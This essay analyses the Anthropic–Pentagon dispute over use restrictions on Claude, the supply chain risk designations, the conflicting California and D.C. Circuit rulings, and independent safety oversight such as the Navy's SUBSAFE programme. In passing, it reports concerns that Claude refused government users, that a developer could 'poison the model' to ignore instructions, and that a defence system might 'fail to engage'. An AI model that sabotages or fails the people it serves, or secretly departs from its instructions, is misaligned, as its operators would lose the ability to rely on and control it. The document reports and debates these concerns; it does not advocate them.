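The first disputed conversation took place at a meeting on 4 December. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the department to phone for exceptions. In his memo of 2 March, he turned this into a claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denies it. TechCrunch's *New court filing reveals Pentagon told Anthropic the two sides were nearly aligned* reports that Anthropic argues in sworn declarations that the government relied on claims it had never raised during the negotiations.

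Both accounts could come from the same remark. If Michael asked about an incoming missile, as he says he did, someone from Anthropic may have answered that he could always call. The speaker would have meant to sound flexible, but Michael would have heard that a company executive would decide whether a base could defend itself. This is a guess, and there is little evidence to check it against. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites only Michael's declaration for the meeting, and he made it almost sixteen weeks later. After a meeting like this, a developer should email the customer a summary the same day and ask for corrections.

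The other conversation was between an unnamed Anthropic executive and a company that supplies the department with operational software. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations, even though the existing terms clearly permitted it. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei told the department before the break that he did not object to this one. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael does not say that Anthropic did anything to stop the operation.

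Anthropic has the stronger argument, but the department's annoyance is understandable, because a supplier that asks a third party about a military operation seems to be checking up on its customer. But Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it had few other ways to learn whether users were respecting its limits. The two sides could have avoided the problem by each naming a person with a security clearance to ask and answer such questions after an operation.

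### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government does not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and didn't call the models unsafe, but he said that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. At the end, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

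The rest happened quickly (times are Eastern):

- **26 February:** Amodei says publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **27 February:** At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation at 5:14 p.m. OpenAI reaches its own agreement the same day.
- **2 March:** Michael completes a memo that calls Anthropic a "hostile party". OpenAI and the department amend their agreement.
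- **3 March:** Hegseth signs the designation.
- **4 March:** In the morning, Michael emails Amodei about the latest contract draft and writes, "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 p.m. Hegseth's office sends Anthropic the letter announcing the designation he signed the day before.

The two sides describe the last offer before the deadline differently. Anthropic said that the new language was "framed as compromise" but came with legalese that would let the department ignore the safeguards "at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Michael had made the same argument, saying that a company that takes the department on as a customer has to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

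The threat made refusing far more expensive. Anthropic's direct agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, a 10% chance of the penalties had an expected cost of at least $200 million, as much as losing the whole agreement. A developer should do this calculation before it sets its limits, while it can still reduce its dependence on customers that the government could scare away.

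Anthropic had some reason to think the department was bluffing, because its two threats were hard to reconcile: one implied that Claude was indispensable and the other that it was dangerous. An official had also told reporters that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". But a customer that badly needs a supplier can still punish it, and may be angrier because of that need.

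Giving in might not have protected Anthropic. The government's lawyers later argued that the company might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract's terms. The district court took this as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the penalties. That conclusion seems too strong to me, since Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic agreed, and lawyers often find new arguments after the event. Still, before conceding, a developer should get a written promise that the concession will end the threat.

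### "Very close"

According to AIChief, Michael's email of 4 March concerned the same two restrictions the government was about to cite as evidence of a security threat. He thanked Amodei for being fast and said he was "running out of time".

The court found this hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier. It concluded that the government had been negotiating with Anthropic while preparing to punish it publicly, and might well have made a quiet deal after the punishment. The government argued that a department intent on retaliation would not have kept negotiating. Michael may also simply have wanted a deal and hoped that a finished contract would persuade Hegseth to reverse his decision.

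An internal memo may have ended that hope. On 27 February, Amodei wrote to his staff about OpenAI's deal and the administration in much harsher terms than he used in his public statement. The memo leaked, and the government's index of the court record dates the published article to 4 March, the day of Michael's email. Amodei apologised and said that talks with the department had been productive. Michael replied on X that there was "no active" negotiation (Fortune, 2026). The timing suggests that the leak did some damage, but Hegseth had already signed the designation, and the court's findings do not explain why the talks ended.

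A developer threatened with penalties should ask early whether the official it is negotiating with has the authority to withdraw the threat. If not, the developer should ask for a short standstill, signed by someone who has that authority, during which the customer imposes no penalty and neither side talks to the press. If the customer refuses, the developer at least knows that it is negotiating with the wrong person.

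### How OpenAI reached an agreement

Michael says he contacted OpenAI because he feared relying on one supplier. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) describes, he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed or ignored instructions. He said he wanted every company's models. Any sensible buyer would want a second source for something so important, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

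OpenAI could sign because it accepted the principle that Anthropic had refused, and its contract permits use for all lawful purposes. It relied on cloud-only deployment, its own filters and cleared staff to enforce its limits. It had previously stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. It also says it wanted to calm the conflict between the department and the AI companies. It asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic and said the company should not be designated a supply chain risk.

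In the best-known criticism, a leaked memo, Amodei called the deal about 80% "safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying as "straight up lies". Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not neutral. He was wrong to dismiss the deployment controls, which were stronger than his own company's, but he was right to be suspicious of the contract's wording.

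OpenAI's staff were divided, and some publicly supported a competitor. On 26 February, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter backing Amodei's stand. In March, a group from the same two companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. The letter came out before OpenAI signed its contract, and the brief concerns Anthropic's treatment, so neither is good evidence of what the staff thought of that contract.

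OpenAI says it amended the agreement to make its principles "as clear as possible". The agreement needed clarifying because OpenAI had announced that the contract made explicit that lawful use did not cover mass domestic surveillance, but the published text ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring. The Decoder describes the amendment as hasty and says it came during the public row, so criticism probably played a part.

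The amendment also suggests that the department's objection to Anthropic was not mainly about surveillance. Within days of the break, the department accepted an explicit limit from OpenAI, which had already conceded the general principle. A developer could therefore accept a broad permission and then negotiate specific prohibitions within it, but once the developer has signed, the customer doesn't have to agree to them. OpenAI got its amendment when the department had just lost its main supplier and needed the new deal to work. It would be safer to ask a sceptical lawyer to attack the text before signing.

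### Arguing in private or in public

Most of the evidence on how to negotiate comes from this one dispute. OpenAI's agreement is not an independent second case, because the department signed it on the day it broke with Anthropic. Anthropic also had political enemies before the talks began, including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, who had accused it of fear-mongering in October 2025. A developer with better political connections might get a milder response to the same refusal.

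The private emails stayed polite and produced new drafts until the end, but the public argument went much worse. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. But officials had themselves told reporters in February that they would make the company "pay a price", and on the night of Amodei's public statement Michael called him a liar with a "God-complex", according to Fortune (2026). In their emails, both men had complained about the press coverage.

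Each side's legal argument supports the other's negotiating tactics. Anthropic argued in court that the government punished it for speaking out, in which case its public statements hurt it badly and silence might have saved its business. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, in which case speaking out did Anthropic no harm. The California court agreed with Anthropic, although an appeals court in Washington later upheld the parallel designation.

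Publicity brought Anthropic allies but did not prevent the penalties. Fortune (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties and a former head of the department's AI work raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach.

On balance, a developer should argue privately for as long as the customer does. Once the customer issues a public ultimatum, a short factual statement is reasonable, because silence would leave the customer's account unanswered. Amodei's statement of 26 February was mostly like this. It explained the two limits, acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and offered help with a transition. His memo to staff was a mistake, because he sent it to more than 2,000 people and could not expect it to stay private. The government later used it in court.

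### Fixed limits or exceptions

A fixed limit is predictable, but the customer can respond by thinking of an emergency in which it would be absurd, such as the missile attack that Michael says he raised. The developer would sound fanatical if it refused to make any exception, but if it granted exceptions by telephone, it would seem to be demanding control.

The better approach is to agree on the exceptions in advance. Anthropic was willing to do this to some extent. The day after the meeting with Hegseth, NBC News reported that the company would let the military use its systems for missile defence. If the contract had listed defence against incoming missiles and drones as a permitted use, no phone call would have been needed. Michael refused to separate defensive from offensive weapons, so he might have rejected such a list, but he would have had to explain why.

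In unforeseen emergencies, a named official on the customer's side should decide whether to make an exception to the limit and tell the developer afterwards. This weakens the limit, since an official under pressure may call many things an emergency. The developer can cap the number of exceptions, say at three a year, and require new negotiations after that. No AI company seems to have tried this with the department, so there is no evidence of how well it would work.

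### When to disclose a limit

Anthropic disclosed both of its limits from the start, in its policy for the department. This helped in court, where the judge noted that the restrictions had been the status quo for two years. It didn't prevent the dispute, because the department changed what it would accept.

Early disclosure gives the customer time to find a supplier that asks for less, and a competitor may win the contract by staying quiet. But late disclosure is worse for both sides, because by then the customer has built its plans around the model and the developer seems to be exploiting that dependence.

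A developer that limits how its model can be used should also tell the customer what evidence it has for the limit. In its complaint, Anthropic says it never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. For the weapons limit, telling a customer this is more useful than saying the model is unreliable, because it leads naturally to an offer to test. The department could have proposed a joint trial on a simulated battlefield, with an agreed error rate at which Anthropic would reconsider the limit, though Anthropic would have had to accept that the model might pass.

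### Acting alone or with competitors

The department's greatest leverage was that other companies would sell without Anthropic's conditions. Staff at Google and OpenAI warned in an open letter that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". More than 330 people had signed the letter by 27 February. By the next day, OpenAI had signed an agreement with the department.

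The employees are describing a standard prisoner's dilemma. If all the leading developers keep a limit, the department has to accept it or do without the best models. If one gives way, it wins the contract and the others lose the business without preventing the use. Each company is therefore tempted to give way first, even if all would prefer to keep the limit.

The government can fairly answer that a group of companies agreeing on what the armed forces may do is even less democratic than one company doing so. American competition law may also forbid such an agreement. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. A joint refusal over safety rather than pay might fare better, but developers should not take that risk. Companies can more safely publish their own limits separately,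 lobby Congress together, and each ask the government to extend any protection they win to every developer. OpenAI did the last of these.

OpenAI's request and the letter do not seem to have helped Anthropic much, although the letter may have made OpenAI's managers more careful about the amendment. Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, one of the competitors, according to The Next Web. The court did not find that this influenced him, but a developer can reasonably ask, before talks begin, that the government's negotiator have no stake in its rivals.

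### Offering an orderly handover

Amodei's repeated offer to help the department move to another supplier is the best evidence that Anthropic was not trying to coerce the military. The district court relied on that offer in concluding that when Trump and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the department, they meant its public criticism.

The offer also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because a customer that knows it can leave smoothly has less reason to compromise. The offer did not reassure the department either, which announced that Anthropic would keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

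The developer should put the handover in the original contract, with a fixed period, a price and a list of the staff who will help, because a customer that has stopped trusting the developer will put little weight on a promise made by email. The contract could, for example, require 180 days of continued service on the existing terms after either side gives notice. The developer would have to keep supplying a customer it had fallen out with, but its limits would still apply during that period, and the customer could not plausibly claim that a refusal would leave its troops without a working system overnight.

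## What the government may lawfully do after a refusal

When a developer refuses the government's terms, the government can buy another company's model, and nobody disputes its right to do so. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every point but never required the Defense Department to use Claude. The department can also end an existing contract early, exclude the supplier from its contracts, or perhaps compel it to sell. Each step needs more legal justification than the one before, and the courts have so far disagreed about exclusion.

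### Ending a contract for convenience

Federal procurement contracts normally let the government end the contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, which is called termination for convenience. Under the standard commercial clause, the contractor receives a share of the price that matches the share of work done, plus reasonable costs caused by the termination. If an agency ends a $10 million contract when the work is 40% complete, the developer gets $4 million plus costs such as cancelling rented servers, but no profit on the other $6 million. Other transaction agreements include this right only if the parties write it in, so a developer can negotiate a notice period or a fee.

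The government doesn't need a good reason to terminate a contract, but some reasons are unlawful. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, and a contractor needs very strong evidence to prove bad faith. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech, although courts must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. It isn't clear that the current administration accepts this limit. Its lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked in Lin's court whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

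Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observes that the department did not wind down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. One good reason not to rely on them was that the department mostly used Claude inside other companies' products, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would have left the model in place. It could have told each prime contractor to remove Claude, but an exclusion order covers all of them at once.

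### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

The department used two statutes on the same day. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that the global trade in information technology left military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Small differences in wording between their definitions of "supply chain risk" decided the litigation.

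| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | Secretary of Defense | Head of an executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Systems at risk | National security systems | Information technology that the Act covers |
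| Warning the supplier first | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

The government can also blacklist contractors through an ordinary procedure called debarment, which normally follows misconduct such as fraud and gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Lin suggested that Congress left these protections out of Section 3252 because it expected to use the law against hostile foreigners, who mostly have no right to due process.

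On 27 February, Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Neither statute authorises such a ban, and the Justice Department described a much narrower restriction in court. It said the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

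By then the announcements had done a lot of damage. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. A developer in this position should quickly tell its customers, in writing, exactly which work an order covers.

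### The interim orders

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because suppliers must challenge actions under the two statutes in different courts. The California case covered the Section 3252 designation and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. The D.C. Circuit case covered FASCSA, which requires a company to petition that court directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

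On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation that existed before the announcements but left the department free to replace Claude by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

On 8 April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

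Even on this faster schedule, Anthropic waited almost seven months after the designation for a ruling. A developer should therefore expect to be excluded for at least half a year, even if it eventually wins.

### The California ruling

Lin began her ruling of 27 August by asking whether Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation were not protected. Lin disagreed, because limits on how the government uses frontier AI are a matter of public concern.

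She relied heavily on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The penalties also came the day after Amodei's public statement.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin found that it had not shown this, partly because the department had operated under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

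Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Judge Lin held that this leniency did not apply because banning Anthropic from every federal agency and ordering private firms to boycott it went beyond what a customer does. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by harming its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without hearing from the company first. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed it had suffered no real stigma, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth followed her injunction. She thought a hearing could have made a difference, because Anthropic would have explained that it had no access to models running on the department's systems.

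Finally, she found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The department admitted to procedural errors, which she did not find harmless, and the record did not show which less intrusive measures the department had considered. Hegseth's boycott went beyond what the statute allowed.

Lin set the designation aside and issued an injunction. But Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary measures.

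The ruling is most convincing on the breadth of the penalties, since a fear of sabotaged weapons can't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude. The finding on motive is harder to be sure of, because Anthropic refused a contract term and criticised the government in the same week, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Both had sounded sceptical of Anthropic at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao's description of Claude as "a fundamental black box".

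The majority began by deferring heavily to the government. As Steptoe explains, it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

It then interpreted "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as excerpted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under this neutral meaning, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intent.

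The majority next noted that Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse some tasks, had refused government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms covered an overseas military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's main inference, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

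The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The constitutional claims failed too. The majority found that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a fair chance to contest them afterwards. It treated the lack of an earlier hearing as harmless, because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found that the speech had not caused the harm. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

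Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that FASCSA required the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252, and that Anthropic therefore did not fit the definition. (A case summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket says she argued that Anthropic did fit it, apparently because someone left out a "not".) She wrote that Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She warned that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

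The statute's wording gives some support to each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it had written "subvert", which suggests it wanted a broader law. But the definition also covers anyone who may "maliciously introduce unwanted function". If "otherwise manipulate" already covers every unwanted function, whatever the reason for it, then "maliciously" adds nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that make a word redundant, and they usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. I think Henderson's reading is better, though the majority's is not absurd.

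The majority's practical argument is better than its reading of the text. If a missile defence fails, as many people die whether the cause was a well-meant refusal or sabotage, and a defence secretary shouldn't have to prove malice before removing a part he can't rely on. But he can remove it under the ordinary procurement rules, without calling its maker a security threat.

### How both rulings can stand

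The rulings concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit held only that FASCSA doesn't require a bad motive. It did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 does, or her finding that Anthropic had none. A company can therefore meet FASCSA's definition without meeting Section 3252's.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because both courts were looking at the same week of events. They differ partly because Lin was reviewing two angry social media posts, a government-wide ban and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing one formal procurement decision. The courts also disagreed about the evidence. The D.C. Circuit majority took the question about the overseas operation as a sign that Claude might not perform when needed, but Lin found nothing in the same incident to justify the penalties.

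Either designation is enough to keep Anthropic out of defence work, so it must defeat both to return. The California ruling removed the president's ban, and the FASCSA decision covers only the Defense Department's contracts, so civilian agencies may buy Claude again but don't have to.

The scope of the surviving exclusion is also unclear. In October Steptoe reported that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, a step required to apply the exclusion broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nevertheless advises contractors to treat the exclusion as active. That is sensible advice, because a contractor has far more to lose from violating an order than from replacing a model.

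### Refusals and public statements after the rulings

Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of FASCSA could apply to all of them. OpenAI's adjustable filters seem to fit the words "arrange, operate, or control" even better than Claude Gov does. OpenAI's main protection is that the department is satisfied with the company for now.

A developer can reduce the risk by separating its contractual limits from its training. The majority's main worry was that Anthropic would secretly or openly train its side of a contract dispute into the next model. A developer could promise:

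"The contractor has not trained this model to enforce the use restrictions in this contract and will not train later versions to do so without 60 days' written notice. Annex A lists the categories of request that the contractor has trained the model to refuse, with the refusal rates measured in testing."

The department could check the annex against its own tests. But a developer that can't see how the customer uses its model would, by making this promise, give up its only technical way to enforce a restriction. If the developer considers a restriction vital, it may prefer to train the model to refuse, disclose the refusal, and accept that the department may buy something else.

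The developer should also suggest alternatives to exclusion before the customer decides. It could offer to freeze the current version for a year, give the department longer to test new versions, or help install a second supplier's model as a backup. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and that finding is harder to defend if the developer has already proposed three such measures in a dated letter. The letter might not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion, given how much deference the D.C. Circuit showed, but it takes little effort to write.

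The rulings agree that a developer's speech about military AI is protected. But if the developer also refuses a contract term, the government can give that refusal as a lawful explanation for cutting it off. In California, Anthropic won largely because officials had announced their anger on social media. It would be much harder for a developer to win a case against an official who said nothing in public and wrote a dry memo about contract terms.

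A developer that wants to speak publicly during talks should keep evidence of how the customer's position changed afterwards. It should save each draft and ask for the reasons behind any new threat in writing. If the department praised the model on Monday and called it a security risk on Friday, and the only thing that happened in between was the developer's newspaper interview, a court may infer that the department was retaliating for the interview.

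### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a majority of the court's active judges must approve. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that the department skipped the notice FASCSA requires, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

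A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and the Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On 18 November, according to Foretek, the government replied that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept, because the panel's reading could apply to any technology company that sells to the government and controls how its product works.

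Morse predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, since full-court rehearings are rare. The court does not seem to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. If it does, it would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force until the full court ruled or suspended it.

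In the California case, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. When National Law Review described the case in the autumn, nothing had happened since Lin's August decision. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment. That period would have ended around 26 October, and there seem to be no reports of an appeal. The government may see little need to appeal while the FASCSA designation keeps Anthropic out of defence contracts.

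### Compelling a developer to sell

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government its strongest power over a supplier. The president can require a company to accept contracts necessary for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The Act also protects a company from damages claims if obeying an order makes it break contracts with other customers.

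Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so any order under them now depends on a later extension. A developer that receives a threat should first have its lawyers check that the power is in force.

Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February but chose to exclude the company instead. Lin later treated the threat as evidence that the department did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

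Whether the Act covers an AI model depends on what the government orders. If it orders more of the same model on the existing terms, the Act probably applies, much as it would to a factory that makes radios. No court seems to have decided whether the government could also use the Act to remove a use restriction or force a developer to retrain its model.

To justify removing a restriction, the government would argue that its power to require a company to accept a contract includes the power to set the contract's terms. It would say that otherwise any supplier could defeat the Act by attaching a condition it knew the military would reject. It could add that the model already exists, so the developer wouldn't have to make anything new.

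The developer would cite the Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders, 15 CFR Part 700. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A published usage policy that applies to every customer looks like such a term. The government could answer that the phrase refers to commercial matters such as price and credit. Anthropic's case would also be weaker than most because it had written a special policy for the department, which showed that its terms were negotiable.

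An order to retrain the model would be harder for the government to defend. The same regulation lets a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a version of Claude without its refusals is arguably a new product. Anthropic might also argue that the values it trains into Claude are a form of expression, so an order to change them would compel speech. Courts have not settled this. The government would reply that Anthropic already makes different versions for different customers, and that adjusting a model is more like making a minor change to a product than publishing an opinion.

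In the best-known recent precedent, President Trump used the Defense Production Act in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally sell. But the company had already started work on them with a ventilator maker, so the case doesn't show whether the government could have forced an unwilling company to do it.

Even a lawful order might not get the department a model it trusts. Retraining takes skilled engineers, and they can resign. Those who stayed would be building a system they objected to, for a customer that says it can't see inside the model. Forcing a hostile developer to train a new version makes little sense if officials fear it might hide something in that version. An order to keep supplying the existing model for a few months, while the department installs a replacement, would be much easier to justify and enforce. Congress could write that distinction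 into the Act at its next renewal.

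## Bringing in independent testers, inspectors and the legislature

Courts can decide whether the government treated a developer lawfully, but they can't test a model. The developer earns money when the model ships, and the customer wants it soon, so each has a reason to believe whichever test results suit it. An outside body can settle the dispute if it has the skill and access to judge the model and neither side can punish it for its findings.

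These bodies differ greatly in power. Some can only advise, and officials can ignore their advice. Others publish their findings, which makes them harder to ignore, although they can't publish much about classified work. A body is stronger if the customer can't proceed without its approval. Those who want to go ahead then have to provide the evidence, whereas before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to provide evidence for stopping. Very few bodies can stop something that is already in use.

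### The Navy's submarine safety programme

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. According to *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008), the most probable cause was a pipe failure in a seawater system that flooded the engine room.

The Navy had some warning before Thresher sank. *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (The Day, 2013) reports that during the ship's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors checked 145 pipe joints with a new ultrasonic method and found about 14% below standard. The ship had roughly 3,000 of these joints, so if the sample was typical, about 420 were below standard when it put to sea. Nobody had the job of keeping the ship in port until the rest were checked.

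Within two months the Navy was working on a new programme, SUBSAFE, which it formally established that December. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes the programme as giving "maximum reasonable assurance" that hulls will stay watertight and that submarines can recover from flooding. SUBSAFE covers systems that are exposed to seawater or critical to that recovery, and leaves most other dangers to other programmes. This narrow scope probably helps, because the Navy can more easily be very strict about a short list of systems.

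The Navy certifies each submarine's design, materials, fabrication and testing, and every step needs records that someone else can check. A weld without a record doesn't count as good, however skilled the welder. Government inspectors at the shipyard review the work, and headquarters audits it again, according to slides from the U.S. Navy. A certification audit of the ship comes before sea trials and unrestricted operations. Separate audits check whether the shipyard follows the rules.

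The programme also divides authority for each certification among three separate offices, according to Navy slides published by the National Academies. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, an independent technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and an independent safety and quality authority checks that the shipyard has met them. The manager may pick the cheapest design that the technical authority accepts, but can't accept a design himself.

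The equivalent for the target-nominating model would be an office that certifies each version for each use. It might accept version 7 for daytime images, but for night images only if an analyst reviews every nomination. The programme manager could then pay for analysts or wait for version 8, but couldn't decide to use version 7 at night without that review. The comparison is imperfect because a submarine's hull changes mainly in a shipyard, while a model may change every month. The office would therefore need either many auditors or slower releases.

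SUBSAFE's record is excellent. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost the Scorpion, an uncertified submarine that sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had lost no certified submarine in 50 years, and there seem to be no reports of one since. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull stayed watertight and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

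The comparison with the years before 1963 slightly overstates the programme's effect, because early submarines were primitive and some sank in collisions that no pipe inspection would have prevented. Part of the separation also came more than 20 years after Thresher. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy set up the independent safety office only in 1985, after a review of the whole programme, and that its audits then found discrepancies in systems SUBSAFE covered.

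### NASA's weaker version

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended a similar arrangement for NASA. They had found that the shuttle programme controlled the budget and schedule as well as the safety requirements and the waivers from them. They proposed an independent technical authority that would control the requirements, decide on every waiver, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

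Sullivan described SUBSAFE to the House Science Committee that October. At the same hearing, Bowman recommended central authority and clear accountability, based on his experience running the Navy's nuclear reactors, but he did not tell NASA how to organise itself (Bowman, 2003, *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*).

NASA did create a technical authority, but the agency's administrator could still overrule safety objections. Before the shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended waiting until engineers had redesigned some foam-covered parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

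Griffin may well have been right, and he overruled his experts openly, which was a big improvement on 1986. But he was also responsible for the schedule when he made the final decision. In practice, NASA's technical authority could advise and record its dissent, while the Navy's can withhold its approval.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The Defense Department has an independent tester too, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, and the Senate must confirm its director, according to MeriTalk. Operational tests are supposed to show whether a weapon meets its specifications and whether it will be useful in combat, as Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025) explains.

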